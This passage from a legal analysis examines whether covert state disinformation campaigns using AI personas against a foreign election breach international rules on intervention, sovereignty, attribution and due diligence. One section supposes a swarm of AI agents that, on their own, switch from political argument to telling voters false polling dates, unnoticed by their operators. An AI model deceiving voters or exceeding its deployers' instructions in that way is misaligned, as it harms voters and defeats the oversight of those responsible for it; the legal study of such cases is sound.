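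Corn tries to keep this approach from outlawing too much. Open influence stays lawful, and deception is unlawful only if it concerns a protected matter and the state intends to affect the outcome. He would also weigh the potential impact against the importance of the interest, with a "strong presumption" of illegality for covert deception aimed at an electorate. These limits would allow Obama's speech but might not allow Radio Free Europe, which the CIA secretly funded until the early 1970s while it broadcast news to countries under communist censorship. Corn's supporters would have to either condemn such stations or explain why hidden sponsorship matters less when the broadcasts are true.

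Corn's argument is also about how states ought to interpret the law, rather than what the law already is. He writes that states "should" draw on these principles, and he acknowledges that states have generally rejected proposals to ban propaganda. The idea has support even among people associated with the strict reading. Michael Schmitt, the general editor of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, has suggested that the covert nature of the 2016 troll operation arguably deprived American voters of their freedom of choice. But many more governments would have to support the idea for it to become custom.

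### Campaigns that dominate a debate

Wheatley takes a middle position. He thinks a state can coerce the mind as well as the will and the body, an idea he takes from brainwashing and from laws against coercive control in relationships, such as the offence England and Wales created in 2015. Under British guidance, that offence requires a purposeful pattern of behaviour over time, so a single incident is not enough. Wheatley applies the same reasoning to propaganda. He regards one fake story as only manipulation, but thinks a sustained campaign becomes coercive if it aims to pollute public debate so badly that people can no longer make a meaningful choice, or to make a single narrative so dominant that they see only one option.

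Hardly any real campaign comes close. Wheatley himself observes that controlling another country's information environment is still almost impossible, although he thinks social media makes it easier. State A's personas would have to compete with B's own politicians and news organisations, as the Russian trolls did with American ones in 2016. He can answer that the campaign need not succeed, because the test is what a reasonable observer would take its objective to be. But a sponsor that hopes to tip a close race by a few thousand votes isn't trying to destroy anybody's capacity to choose, since it needs most voters to go on behaving normally.

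AI personas may make the comparison with coercive control somewhat less far-fetched. Unlike a broadcast, a persona that befriends a lonely person might isolate her and respond to her doubts for weeks. If State A used personas this way, a few of their conversations could be coercive in Wheatley's sense, but much more would be needed to show that State A had coerced State B.

Other lawyers propose criteria for assessing campaigns. Sean Watts, whose work Corn discusses, looks at an operation's scale, its effects and its reach among people who did not choose to be involved. Steven Barela proposes scale, reach and precision. Such criteria would help distinguish State A's 5.6 million messages from a diplomat's single fake account. Considering precision might also help identify a campaign that sends false polling dates only to one party's supporters, which would be missed by counting messages alone.

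Scale shows how much influence an operation might have, but scale alone can't show that the influence is of a forbidden kind. The BBC World Service reaches far more people than any persona network on record, and almost nobody thinks it coerces them. Corn raises two further problems with Watts's test. The test depends on harm that has already happened, but states need a rule they can invoke beforehand. The number of people deceived is also a poor guide in elections, since a few votes can decide a close one.

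In *Artificial Intelligence-Enhanced Disinformation and International Law*, Benincasa (2023) worries that governments formed their views when the main concern was how bots, trolls and targeted advertising distributed disinformation. AI now produces the content as well, and he cites research that found AI-written messages at least as persuasive as human ones. He wants democracies to specify which methods or effects make disinformation coercive. That would help, but greater persuasiveness alone does not make a message coercive, because the listener is still just as free to reject it. If AI changes the legal answer, it is more likely to do so through concealment and scale.

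### Whose will, and does the campaign have to work?

The rule protects states, but State A spoke only to individuals. One could therefore object that nobody coerced State B, since its officials held the election, counted the votes and installed the winner as its constitution requires.

Coercing voters in their choice of government also coerces their state, so this objection goes too far. If State A's soldiers had stood outside polling stations and threatened to shoot supporters of one party, no court would accept that only the voters had been coerced. The *Nicaragua* judgment also covers indirect intervention. The persona campaign is a doubtful case of coercion because its method, talking to people, is so unlike threatening them.

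Governments also disagree about whether an intervention has to succeed. The African Union's 2024 position treats an unsuccessful attempt as unlawful. Costa Rica considers it enough that a state intends to coerce, uses coercive methods or eventually causes coercive effects. New Zealand requires both significant effects and an intention to deprive the state of control, although it accepts that one may sometimes infer the intention from the effects. Romania requires a causal link between the coercive act and an effect on the target's affairs, and the CCDCOE has listed such a link as a condition of the rule.

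Wheatley has the stronger argument on *Nicaragua*. The court condemned American support for the contras without asking whether it had brought down the government or changed its policies. But supporting an armed rebellion is coercive whether or not it works, so the judgment does not help decide whether a method that consists only of speech is coercive.

If State B must prove that the campaign had an effect, it has little chance with Versions 1 and 2. It would have a better chance with Version 3, because it could look for people who tried to vote on the wrong day, and the best chance with Version 4 if a riot took place.

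### What governments say about disinformation

Some governments go well beyond the cautious European positions. Costa Rica's 2023 statement lists electoral disinformation among the possible breaches, including campaigns that "mislead the electorate about the vote itself, candidates, electoral polls or results". That covers Versions 2 and 3 almost word for word. The statement also mentions hostile propaganda that interferes in a state's affairs, which might cover Version 1.

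Iran goes further. In a 2020 declaration, its armed forces gave "engineering the public opinions on the eve of the elections" as an example of gross intervention, and also condemned sending mass messages to voters to affect a result. On that view even Version 1 is illegal, and so, presumably, is any Iranian network of invented Americans that tries to influence a US election. Iran's conduct weakens its statement as evidence of custom, but the statement would make it awkward for Iran to defend such a network as lawful.

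At the other end, the Czech Republic does not count "propaganda" as a breach of the non-intervention rule unless it breaks some other specific prohibition, such as the ban on inciting genocide. The United States has repeatedly called non-intervention a "relatively narrow rule". Its examples of violations are interfering with a country's ability to hold an election and manipulating the results. Several governments have left the matter open. Italy wants further study of influence activities that manipulate voting behaviour. The Netherlands considers that the rule limits attempts to influence elections through social media, but adds that the definition of coercion is not fully settled. Benincasa found the same range of positions in 2023. He read Canada and Finland as ruling out coercion by disinformation, Poland and New Zealand as accepting that it can happen, and the United States, Italy and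 the Netherlands as somewhere in between.

Newer statements have not narrowed the gap much. New Zealand updated its position in June 2025 but kept its earlier wording on intervention, including the pandemic example. Thailand and South Korea published positions in July 2025. CADE's *Three nations outline cyber law views ahead of UN talks* reports that South Korea affirmed the ban on intervention in domestic affairs, but most of its account of the two documents concerns sovereignty, armed conflict and countermeasures. The Asan Institute, a think tank in Seoul, criticised the national positions available at that time as too general, with states seldom committing themselves on actual or potential scenarios.

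The subject came up again in July 2026 at the first substantive session of the Global Mechanism, the UN's new permanent forum on state conduct in cyberspace. According to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Substantive Plenary Session of the new Global Mechanism* (2026), Costa Rica asked for a more concrete understanding of how the law applies to "digital coercion", among other things. Its delegate said that coercive operations against electoral processes may raise questions under the principle of non-intervention, depending on the circumstances. This statement was more guarded than Costa Rica's 2023 one and didn't mention disinformation. New Zealand's delegate acknowledged that the threshold at which operations become coercive is "less settled" than the rule itself. Switzerland, speaking for 33 countries including Germany, Brazil and Egypt, listed sovereignty and intervention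 first among the areas that need further discussion.

Portugal raised a problem that any broad reading has to solve. Its delegate condemned state-sponsored disinformation but insisted that governments must also protect free expression across borders, including anonymous expression. Many real people post under false names, some to avoid prison. Portugal suggested acting against campaigns on the basis of "artificial behavior", which would make the sponsor and the coordination the grounds for action rather than the opinions. State B could then condemn State A's network without claiming that a citizen who wrote the same posts under a pseudonym had done anything wrong.

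Governments have so far accepted that coercive election interference is unlawful, but not that deceiving voters is coercive in itself. Several have more or less said that it is not.

### The four versions under each reading

The table applies each reading to State A's campaign. It assumes that B can prove who ran the personas and why.

| Reading of coercion | Version 1: opinions | Version 2: fabricated facts | Version 3: false voting instructions | Version 4: incitement to riot |
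|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsion (Tallinn Manual, Norway, Denmark) | No | No | Arguable | Probably |
| Loss of control (Australia, UK) | No | Probably not | Yes, if many voters lose their vote | Probably |
| Will "manifestly bent" (Germany) | No | Only with grave political effects | Yes, if significant groups do not vote | Yes, if unrest disrupts the election |
| Covert deception (Corn) | Presumably | Yes | Yes | Yes |
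| Coercion of the mind (Wheatley) | Probably not | Only if lies dominate the debate | Arguable | Probably |
| Scale and reach (Watts, Barela) | Unclear | Possibly | Yes, if widespread | Probably |

Version 4 is the easiest case. The 1970 declaration already condemns inciting violent subversion, and Wheatley traces the ban on encouraging another country's citizens to revolt back to Emer de Vattel in 1758. The point of storming a counting centre is to stop officials by force from counting votes, and the court in *Nicaragua* regarded physical force as obvious coercion. That answers the objection State A could make that a mob at a counting centre is not a revolution. State A could also object that nobody came. It might then be in the clear under Germany's reading, but not under the African Union's, which treats a failed attempt as unlawful.

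In Version 3, B's case gets stronger as more people are affected. New Zealand refers to depriving "a significant part of the electorate" of the ability to vote, and Canada's example is a hack that stops a significant number of citizens from voting. No government has set a number, but if the personas misled 200 people in a country of 10 million voters, most governments would probably treat it only as a crime under B's own law. B's case would be much stronger at 200,000, and it should not matter much whether malware or a lie about the election date kept those people from voting.

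The positions differ most sharply on Version 2. State B could rely on Austria's example, Costa Rica's reference to misleading voters about candidates, and Corn. State A could point to Canada, the Czech Republic and Wheatley's example of a fake video, and add that politicians everywhere spread false stories about their rivals without anyone calling the result coerced. It also helps A that B must prove the breach. On the law as it stands in late 2026, B would probably lose unless the forgeries led to something as visible as a resignation or serious unrest.

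To argue that Version 1 is coercive, B can cite Corn's presumption, Iran's declaration and perhaps Costa Rica's mention of hostile propaganda. Most other governments would see 5,000 invented citizens expressing opinions as influence, however dishonest, rather than coercion. Unlike an open broadcast, the personas hide from voters that a foreign state is speaking, but no state has yet published a position under which that concealment alone amounts to coercion.

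## Is a campaign unlawful if it violates sovereignty without coercion?

State B might do better with a claim that doesn't depend on coercion. Many governments hold that a state breaks international law whenever it violates another state's sovereignty, meaning its supreme authority over its own territory and government, even without coercion. On that view, B would only need to show that State A's persona campaign violated B's sovereignty. But Britain denies that such a rule exists for online operations, and the governments that accept it disagree about what it forbids.

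### A rule or only a principle?

Everyone agrees that sovereignty matters in law, but they disagree about whether it is a rule that a state can breach directly or only the principle from which specific bans, such as the ban on intervention, derive.

Britain takes the second view. In his 2018 speech *Cyber and International Law in the 21st Century*, Attorney General Jeremy Wright called sovereignty fundamental but was "not persuaded" that it creates any specific ban on cyber activity beyond the ban on intervention. Braverman repeated this in *International Law in Future Frontiers* (2022). She argued that a prohibition must be "clearly established in international law", which is close to the *Lotus* presumption. She also wanted to protect the legitimate online activity that crosses borders "millions of times a second". Both ministers said Britain can conduct offensive cyber operations, some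 of which a sovereignty rule might make illegal.

The case law favours the other side, at least for physical intrusions. In the *Corfu Channel* case of 1949, the ICJ held that the British navy had violated Albania's sovereignty by sweeping mines in Albanian waters. The court reached the same conclusion in *Nicaragua* about American flights over the country. Smulders (2026) points out in *International law and the challenge of disinformation* that those flights were neither a use of force nor an intervention, so a state can violate sovereignty without coercing anyone. Britain can reply that messages, unlike ships and aircraft, don't enter a country. But Smulders, following the legal scholar Henning Lahmann, doubts that calling sovereignty a principle rather than a rule is decisive. Even if it is only a principle, more specific rights to territorial integrity and political independence follow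 from it, and B could rely on those.

Most states that responded to the British view rejected it, according to Lawfare, an online publication on national security law. France, Germany and the Netherlands treat sovereignty as a binding rule online. *International law* (Gronke and Steinbrecher, 2026), a study of the UN talks held from 2021 to 2025, also lists Brazil, Japan, Singapore and South Africa as supporters of this position. The talks did not reach consensus on the point.

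The United States has not committed to a position. In a 2021 statement, it accepted that an operation on another state's territory could break international law even if it is neither a use of force nor an intervention. But it added that remote operations on computers in another state are not unlawful in themselves, especially when they have little or no effect in that state. Pijpers counts the United States and Israel among the states that have chosen to stay silent on whether sovereignty is a rule.

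Two regional bodies have since strengthened the case for a rule. In its common position of January 2024, the African Union, speaking for 55 states, calls respect for territorial sovereignty "a primary rule that is firmly established in international law" (quoted on the blog EJIL: Talk!). It also treats any unauthorized access by a state to ICT infrastructure on foreign territory as unlawful, as Opinio Juris' *The African Union (Rightly) Endorses Pure Sovereignty in Cyberspace* (2024) explains. In November, the Council of the European Union issued its *Declaration on a Common Understanding of International Law in Cyberspace* (2024) on behalf of the EU and its 27 members. Hogan Lovells' *EU Council approves a declaration on the application of international law* reports that, under the declaration, an operation may violate sovereignty if it infringes another state's territorial integrity, or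 interferes with or usurps that state's inherently governmental functions.

The 82 states behind these two texts support the existence of a rule, which makes Britain look fairly isolated, but there is much less agreement about the rule's content. Germany, Canada and Sweden disregard negligible effects, while the African Union requires no harm. Scholars also disagree about how to classify France. Pijpers puts it with the states that treat any breach of a country's infrastructure as a violation, whereas Smulders lists it with those that seem to require significant effects. Chatham House (2019) concluded that customary law had no settled threshold and that lawyers had to assess each case separately, which is still broadly true. Most of these positions also deal mainly with intrusions into computers, and State A's campaign involved no hacking.

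### Is a change of belief an effect on territory?

The EU recognizes the same two kinds of sovereignty violation as Rule 4 of the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*. On territorial violations, the manual's experts agreed that a remote operation violates sovereignty if it causes physical damage. They also counted loss of function, at least when hardware must be repaired or replaced, but disagreed about lesser intrusions such as deleting data. A persona campaign does none of these things, and Pijpers concludes that disinformation will most likely not violate territorial integrity.

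B could argue that a changed mind is an effect on its territory, since the voter lives there. But Smulders cites the lawyer Duncan Hollis, who found "little precedent for treating purely cognitive effects" as breaches of sovereignty. A rule that treated them as breaches would also be hard to limit, because a foreign novel that turns readers in B into pacifists changes minds on B's territory too.

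The argument for a sovereignty violation is stronger when false beliefs lead to physical harm. Lahmann gives the example of people who fall ill or die because false information persuaded them to swallow a harmful substance as a remedy. Version 4 is similar if the crowd injures election officials or wrecks the counting centre. State A would object that the rioters made their own decision. Smulders answers that a state can be responsible for harm that has several causes, though she concedes that causation is exceptionally hard to prove for disinformation. State B would have better evidence than usual, because the personas named the street and the hour.

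B could also argue that the posts themselves intrude on its territory because they travel through cables and servers there. Smulders rejects this as unworkable because legitimate messages use the same equipment. The African Union's test, unauthorized access, looks more promising. State A opened its accounts by lying to platforms that forbid fake identities, so B could say that nobody validly authorized A's access. But a breach of a website's terms is a weak basis for an international claim, because a diplomat who joined a forum under a nickname might then violate sovereignty too. And if the platform's servers are in a third country, that country would be the victim under this theory.

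Renting servers in B would not change much, because the hosting company grants access in return for payment and the equipment keeps working normally. The location of A's staff matters far more. The Tallinn experts considered that a state violates sovereignty if its agents carry out an operation against people in a country while physically present there. In October 2023 somebody painted more than 250 Stars of David on buildings around Paris, and French intelligence reportedly suspected Russia. Pijpers thinks this could be a violation if Russian officials did the painting. By the same reasoning, Version 1, in which A's staff stayed at home, could become unlawful if a single officer ran the personas from a rented flat in B, even though voters would see the same posts.

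### Does running an election include protecting what voters read?

Under the other route in Rule 4, a state violates sovereignty by usurping or interfering with another state's inherently governmental functions, such as holding elections, collecting taxes and enforcing the law. This route requires no physical effect. A state usurps a function when it performs it in the other state's place. Pijpers gives the example of Israel's abduction of Adolf Eichmann from Argentina in 1960 to stand trial in Jerusalem. Interference is a looser idea, roughly obstructing or meddling with a function, and international law has no agreed definition of it.

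Under Pijpers's broad definition, a state interferes with an election if it uses subterfuge and misleading content to discourage people from voting or to manipulate their ability to judge freely. He concludes that Doppelgänger can violate the sovereignty of the countries it targeted if Russia controlled it. Smulders also counts manipulating voters' choices and discrediting the result as interference. On this approach, Version 2 is probably a breach, and Version 1 might be.

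The Tallinn experts were more sceptical, and thought that propaganda generally does not violate sovereignty. Schmitt, the manual's general editor, defends this conclusion by pointing out that states have often spread true and false propaganda during foreign elections. That history is weaker support than it seems, because covert practice is little evidence of *opinio juris*.

A better argument for the narrow view comes from a test that Schmitt proposed with the legal scholar Marko Milanovic. They ask whether an activity is one that "states alone are entitled to perform". Running the vote meets this test, but persuading voters does not, since parties, newspapers and churches all do it. When State A's personas circulate forged bank records, they corrupt the debate, but the election commission can still do all of its work.

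Supporters of the broad view can reply that governments also regulate the debate. Many restrict political advertising before a vote, and only a state can make and enforce such laws. Smulders argues that aggressive disinformation interferes with those powers. If B bans foreign political advertising, for example, A's false identities make the ban very hard to enforce. This is B's best argument on Versions 1 and 2, but, like basing coercion on domestic election laws, it would let B widen the international prohibition just by passing a statute.

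### The risk to foreign criticism

A broad rule against non-coercive interference could give governments a legal claim against foreign critics. Suppose another state's foreign ministry publishes a report on torture in State B's prisons a week before B's election. The report may change votes and reduce trust in the courts, and B's government may call it lies. If protecting what voters read is a governmental function and any interference with it is unlawful, B has a claim against the other state.

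Governments already make complaints of this kind. North Korea accused South Korea of violating its territory by dropping leaflets critical of the regime and setting up loudspeakers along the border, and called this "an act of war". A broad rule could also have covered some of the American operations described in *Expanding Lawful Influence Operations* (Malzac, 2022), such as the CIA's distribution of dissident writings and cassette tapes behind the Iron Curtain under Jimmy Carter. Wright had this danger in mind when he warned that states should not use sovereignty "to undermine fundamental rights and freedoms".

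Smulders accepts that almost all subversive disinformation interferes with a state's authority to some degree, and that it would be illegitimate to treat all of it as unlawful. She would therefore limit the rule to deliberate deception and add a threshold. Whether a campaign meets it would depend on what the falsehood concerns, which state function it affects, whom it targets, and the campaign's timing and scale. One false story would never be enough. Intent would not be a separate requirement, but signs of it, such as persistent efforts to hide the state's role, would count as evidence. She presents this as a proposal for developing the law rather than a description of current law.

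Limiting the rule to deception would protect the torture report if a neutral judge decided what was true, but usually there isn't one. B's own government would decide first, and governments that jail journalists for spreading "false news" would call the report false news too. Concealment is easier to prove than falsehood, since investigators don't have to assess the "retired nurse's" opinions to show that she doesn't exist. But a test based on concealment alone would risk outlawing stations such as Radio Free Europe, as Corn's test does.

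Smulders also considers interference easier to establish when an operation targets decision-makers than when it targets the general public. This helps State A, whose personas talked to ordinary voters. But A ran 5,000 personas for the eight weeks before an election, which counts against it on timing and scale.

### How the four versions fare

The table compares the main approaches, again assuming that B can prove who ran the personas. "No" means that the campaign does not violate sovereignty under that approach, though B may still have a claim for unlawful intervention.

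| Approach | Version 1: opinions | Version 2: fabricated facts | Version 3: false voting instructions | Version 4: incitement to riot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No separate rule (UK) | No | No | No | No |
| Unauthorized access to infrastructure | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Physical effects on territory | No | No | No | Arguable, if people are hurt or property is damaged |
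| Governmental functions, narrow view | No | No | Yes, if more than a few voters are affected | Yes, if the riot disrupts the count |
| Governmental functions, broad view (Pijpers, Smulders) | Arguable | Probably | Yes | Yes |

B would probably lose on Version 1 and, less clearly, on Version 2. Both claims depend on the broad view of governmental functions, which has academic support but conflicts with the Tallinn experts' view of propaganda. A claim over Version 4 could succeed on either route if the riot happens. If nobody turns up, there is no damage and the count goes ahead, so B would do better to rely on the ban on intervention, which some governments apply to failed attempts.

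Version 3 gives B its strongest claim under the sovereignty rule. Telling citizens when and how they can vote is part of running an election, and a false polling date directly obstructs that work. B doesn't have to prove that the personas changed anyone's political opinions. It also avoids the objection that people chose to act as they did, which it would face over the rioters in Version 4. If a persona posed as the election commission and issued the false date as an official notice, B could allege usurpation as well as interference.

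This claim is also the least dangerous to free speech. Journalists and dissidents don't need to give people the wrong polling date, and a court can check the date without judging anyone's political views. So even a government that considers foreign propaganda lawful could condemn Version 3.

Removing the coercion requirement also makes the number of victims less important, but not irrelevant. B would no longer have to show that A took control of the election or kept a significant part of the electorate from voting. But governments that disregard negligible effects might still dismiss a case with only 200 misled voters, and would almost certainly dismiss one in which nobody believed the false date. If State A shares Britain's view, it will deny that sovereignty is a rule that can be broken, and B will have to argue that the campaign was coercive.

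## What if a contractor or private firm runs the personas?

Real campaigns often involve companies. OpenAI thought the seven invented Western journalists looked like a commercial contractor's work, and private vendors ran several of the networks that Anthropic exposed. Suppose a company runs the 5,000 personas instead of State A's own intelligence officers. The rules on intervention and sovereignty bind states, so State B has no claim under them against the company itself. B has to show that the company's conduct counts as A's, or that some state knew about the campaign and failed to act.

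### Whose conduct counts as the state's

The International Law Commission's articles on state responsibility list the situations in which a state is responsible for someone's actions. *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law* (Chen, Coco and colleagues, 2025), a joint study by Chinese and European lawyers, applies them to online operations. Five of the articles matter most for persona campaigns.

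| Article | Conduct that counts as the state's | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Acts of state organs, including bodies without official status that depend completely on the state | An intelligence unit, or a front company that decides nothing for itself |
| 5 | Acts of outside bodies using public authority that the law gives them | A private firm with a legal mandate to run national cyber defence |
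| 7 | Official acts of either group, even if they exceed their authority or disobey orders | An officer who switches the personas to false polling dates without permission |
| 8 | Acts of private people on the state's instructions, or under its direction or control | A contractor whom a ministry tells to send false polling dates |
| 11 | Private acts that the state later acknowledges and adopts as its own | A firm's campaign for which A's president publicly takes responsibility |

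Article 5 will seldom help B. Advertising agencies and lobbyists try to influence foreign opinion every day, so a firm that does this for a government is not necessarily using public authority. Most arguments about contractors will therefore be about Article 8, especially how much control it requires.

In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ set a high standard for attributing private conduct to a state. The United States supported the contras, but the court did not attribute their abuses to it because the evidence did not show that it had "effective control" of the operations in which the abuses took place. According to Chen and colleagues, the state must control the specific operation from start to finish and keep the power to make it fail.

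In 1999 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia proposed a looser test for organised armed groups. It required only "overall control", meaning that the state supports the group and helps to plan its activities in general. The ICJ rejected this test for state responsibility in its 2007 judgment on genocide in Bosnia, because it stretched the link between a state and its responsibility "almost to breaking point". Some lawyers think overall control would suit cyber operations better, since states often work through deniable proxies. Chen and colleagues think it is too early to say that the law has changed, and they doubt that the looser test would solve the problem, because loose groups of hackers are rarely organised like an army.

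But State B has another argument under *Nicaragua*. The court held the United States responsible for its own officials' acts, and found that funding the contras was itself an unlawful intervention. If State A pays a company to incite a riot, B can rely on the payment without having to attribute every post to A. This argument is much weaker if the company only expresses opinions, because paying for non-coercive speech is unlikely to be coercive.

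### From an intelligence unit to a sympathetic firm

An intelligence unit is the simplest case. Its acts are A's acts, whatever the officers' rank and however secret their orders. If a junior officer disobeys orders and turns Version 1 into Version 3, A is still responsible, because Article 7 makes a state responsible for its officers' official acts even when they violate instructions. An officer's private conduct, such as using the personas to run an investment scam for personal profit, is not A's act.

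If A pays a contractor, whether the contractor's conduct is attributable to A depends on what A asked for. The instructions need not be detailed, but they must relate to the operation that broke the law. A contract to send false polling dates to one party's supporters is enough. But a ministry might pay the firm to win votes for leaving B's military alliance, and the firm might decide by itself that false polling dates would work better. Chen and colleagues say that conduct beyond the instructions is not attributable. The International Law Commission's commentary (2007) leaves somewhat more room for attribution, which depends on whether the unauthorised conduct was incidental to the mission or clearly went beyond it. B could argue that a firm hired to win an election by deception was always likely to do this, but a contract that mentions only persuasion would be good evidence for A.

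This gives governments a reason to keep their orders vague. A ministry that asks for "a better result" and never approves a script has less control, and so less responsibility, than one that supervises the work properly. But if the company has one client, takes its staff from the intelligence service and makes no decisions of its own, it may depend so completely on A that Article 4 treats it as an organ of A. B would then not need to find an instruction from A for each operation.

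A sympathetic firm is much harder to connect to A, even if its owner admires A's government, meets its diplomats and runs exactly the campaign that A would have wanted. According to Chen and colleagues, Article 8 is not satisfied by political sympathy, encouragement, shelter, tolerance, general support, or even money and tools. A's gratitude after the election isn't enough either, because Article 11 requires the state to identify the conduct and accept responsibility for it, clearly and at the highest level of government. In the standard example, the 1979 seizure of the US embassy in Tehran, the ICJ treated the militants' occupation as an act of Iran once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities had endorsed it and decided to continue it. A government running a deniable campaign has a strong reason to avoid such a declaration. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0* suggests that a state might also adopt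 an operation by using its own cyber capabilities to protect it, for example if A's service blocked B's attempts to take the firm's servers offline.

### Agents that exceed their instructions

Now suppose that A's officers release a swarm of AI agents to reduce one party's vote, expecting them to argue about the military alliance. After testing messages for three weeks, the agents find that telling people the wrong polling date works better, and they start doing it. Nobody in A's service ordered this or noticed it.

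Legally, an AI agent is a tool. It has no rights or duties under international law, and it isn't a person who could disobey an order in the sense of Article 7. The relevant conduct is that of the officers who chose the goal, gave the agents their accounts and left them running. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026), which deals with AI-initiated cyber operations, similarly treats deployment as the act that triggers responsibility. It relies on a record that identifies the unit or commander who configured and activated the system. Such a record would be excellent evidence, but a covert service is unlikely to hand it over, and Article 4 does not require it.

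Some lawyers who study autonomous weapons would treat the most independent systems as if they were state organs, which would bring in Article 7 by analogy. Whether or not that analogy holds, A can't avoid responsibility by blaming the software when its own agents use it. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (2026) describes an "accountability vacuum" because rules for online platforms exclude states and the law of war assumes human operators. That seems overstated for peacetime persona campaigns, because the general law of state responsibility still applies when a state uses software to write the messages.

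Unplanned conduct matters more when B tries to prove a breach. Some governments, such as New Zealand's, require intent for an unlawful intervention. A's officers had no intent regarding polling dates, though B could point to the goal they gave the agents. If the officers read the logs and let the agents continue, B could infer intent from that. A sovereignty claim would be safer for B because it may not require intent.

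State A might also plead that events were beyond its control. Article 23 of the United Nations text on state responsibility excuses conduct that an irresistible force or unforeseen event makes unavoidable, but not if the state assumed the risk. A service that deploys persuasive agents in an election, with a goal and no limits on their methods, has surely assumed the risk that they will lie.

A state may also be responsible for failures before deployment. *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence* discusses a state's responsibility for failing to ensure, while developing or acquiring a system, that it will comply with international law. The article is about armed forces, but its reasoning could extend to an intelligence service that never tested whether its AI agents would make up a polling date.

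If the agents belong to a contractor, A would argue that it asked the firm for persuasion and that the firm's software went beyond those instructions. Under Article 8, that argument might succeed unless A had effective control of the operation. So A would probably be responsible for the false dates if its own staff had released the agents, but perhaps not if it had paid a company to release them.

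### What does "linked to a state" prove?

Chen and colleagues distinguish technical, political and legal attribution. Technical attribution uses forensic evidence to determine where an operation came from and how it worked. Political attribution is a public declaration that a state was responsible, often based on intelligence. Legal attribution applies the articles to the facts. Only legal attribution can establish that a state committed a wrongful act, although it usually depends on technical evidence. In the July 2026 UN debate, Costa Rica asked governments to develop practices that help keep the three separate, and Malawi's delegate stressed that technical analysis may identify a source, but attribution to a state remains a legal determination.

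An AI laboratory's finding that an operation is "linked to" a state is mainly a technical finding. The laboratory may have the operator's prompts, login records and uploaded documents, which can be better evidence than a government gets from looking at the posts. But "linked to" may mean that the operator works for a ministry, once worked for one, uses the same servers as a known group, or repeats a government's arguments. Only the first comes close to satisfying Article 4, and even then the operator must have acted in an official capacity.

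OpenAI's finding on Dark Clark would still leave B to prove two links, one from the operators to Politology and one from Politology to the Russian state. The second would normally have to amount to instructions, direction or control under Article 8. Anthropic's finding on the "Deadshot" network is more useful for a legal claim because it identifies the operators as officials of the United Arab Emirates. If that is correct and they acted in their official capacity, the effective control test is unnecessary.

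A court would still want to examine the underlying material, and "high confidence" is a rating on a company's own scale, not a legal standard. In *Nicaragua*, the ICJ used press reports only to corroborate other evidence. A laboratory report deserves more weight than a newspaper summary of it because the laboratory holds the original records, but B would be wise to ask for the logs and for an investigator who can explain them.

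International law has no single standard of proof. Chen and colleagues describe four: evidence that is enough unless rebutted, "more likely than not", "clear and convincing", and proof beyond reasonable doubt. The prevailing view among scholars is that a state needs stronger evidence for a more serious response. The ICJ has demanded "fully conclusive" evidence for charges as grave as genocide. A claim about personas would presumably need less, but B would still have to prove its case. Some scholars would require the state where an operation originated to prove its innocence, because it has better access to the facts. The Chinese and European teams both reject this as a statement of current law. UN experts warned in 2015 that an operation's origin in a state's territory or infrastructure may not be enough to attribute it to that state. For example, an operator in a third country could rent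 a server in A's capital to make A look guilty.

B may have obtained its best evidence by hacking the contractor. In *Corfu Channel*, the ICJ relied on mines as evidence even though Britain had unlawfully swept them from Albanian waters. The European lawyers conclude that B could use hacked evidence outside court but would be separately responsible for the intrusion. The Chinese lawyers think that good faith should, in principle, bar its use.

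Governments also disagree about whether accusers must publish their evidence. Gronke and Steinbrecher report that during the UN talks of 2021 to 2025, Iran and Russia wanted technical evidence before anyone attributed responsibility, while Australia, Denmark and France said the law did not oblige them to disclose it. Secrecy may protect B's sources, but it also makes it hard for other governments to tell whether B reached its finding carefully or because it was convenient.

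### The duty to act against others

If B can't prove that A was behind the company, it can still rely on due diligence, a state's duty to take reasonable steps when it knows that someone is using its territory to harm another state's rights. The main authority is again *Corfu Channel*. In October 1946 two British destroyers hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. Britain could not prove who had laid the mines, but in 1949 the court held Albania responsible because Albania watched that coast so closely that it must have known about the minefield, and it had not warned the ships. The court said that no state may knowingly allow its territory to be used for "acts contrary to the rights of other States".

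The duty applies only if the host state knows or, on a wider view, should know about the activity, the activity affects a right of the other state, and the host can do something about it. The host must then take reasonable steps, but it is not responsible merely because they fail. Albania's control of its coast did not by itself prove knowledge, but the court allowed Britain to rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the place where direct proof would be. B would need similar permission to rely on circumstantial evidence if the office, staff and payment records were all in a foreign capital.

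This gives B an alternative claim against State A. If A insists that the firm in its capital is acting alone, B can send A the firm's address and ask A to stop the campaign. A then has to act against its own contractor or explain why it won't.

### A binding duty or voluntary norm 13(c)?

Governments disagree about whether this duty binds them online. In 2015 a UN group of governmental experts put similar language into a list of voluntary norms. Under norm 13(c), states "should not knowingly allow" anyone to use their territory for internationally wrongful acts using ICTs. In the UN talks that followed, according to Gronke and Steinbrecher, France, Thailand, Denmark, Japan and the Czech Republic treated due diligence as an obligation, while Britain wanted to discuss it as one of the voluntary norms. The talks ended in 2025 without agreement on whether due diligence binds states or what it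 requires. The final report did little more than list it among the topics discussed.

The Global Mechanism's July 2026 session did not settle the question either, judging by the United Nations transcript. The EU named due diligence among the "fundamental principles and rules" of international law that apply online, and Estonia called it an obligation. Cuba, which wants a new treaty, said that cyberspace still lacks basic rules on state due diligence. Israel did not address the duty directly but warned against assuming that rules from physical domains apply in the same way to cyberspace, an objection that could be raised against arguments based on a case about sea mines.

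South Africa made the most interesting statement for B. Its delegate repeated the voluntary norm, which uses "should", and then said that a state notified of "harmful activity emanating from its territory" must take reasonable steps to address it. This moves from "should" to "must", and from wrongful acts to harmful ones. It would also make the notified state's knowledge easier to prove, because B could send it a letter. But South Africa described its national position as still developing, so it would be unwise to treat one sentence in a speech as a settled legal view.

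The case for treating the duty as binding seems stronger. The ICJ stated the rule in general terms, and adopting a voluntary norm on the same subject does not cancel an existing obligation. Britain could answer that the 2015 experts would hardly have called the norm voluntary if they had thought the law already required it. Even so, it would be odd if Albania had to warn ships about a minefield but a government could knowingly let a company on its territory disable a neighbour's hospitals.

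States that accept the duty disagree about how much it requires. In the earlier talks, Thailand and Egypt linked it to a state's capabilities. Colombia said in 2026 that the obligation concerning malicious activity by non-state actors should apply equally to all states, regardless of their technological development, though it also proposed technical help for less capable states. The difference may be small in practice, since even a state with no cyber police can pass on a warning or call a hosting company.

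### Does the campaign itself have to be unlawful?

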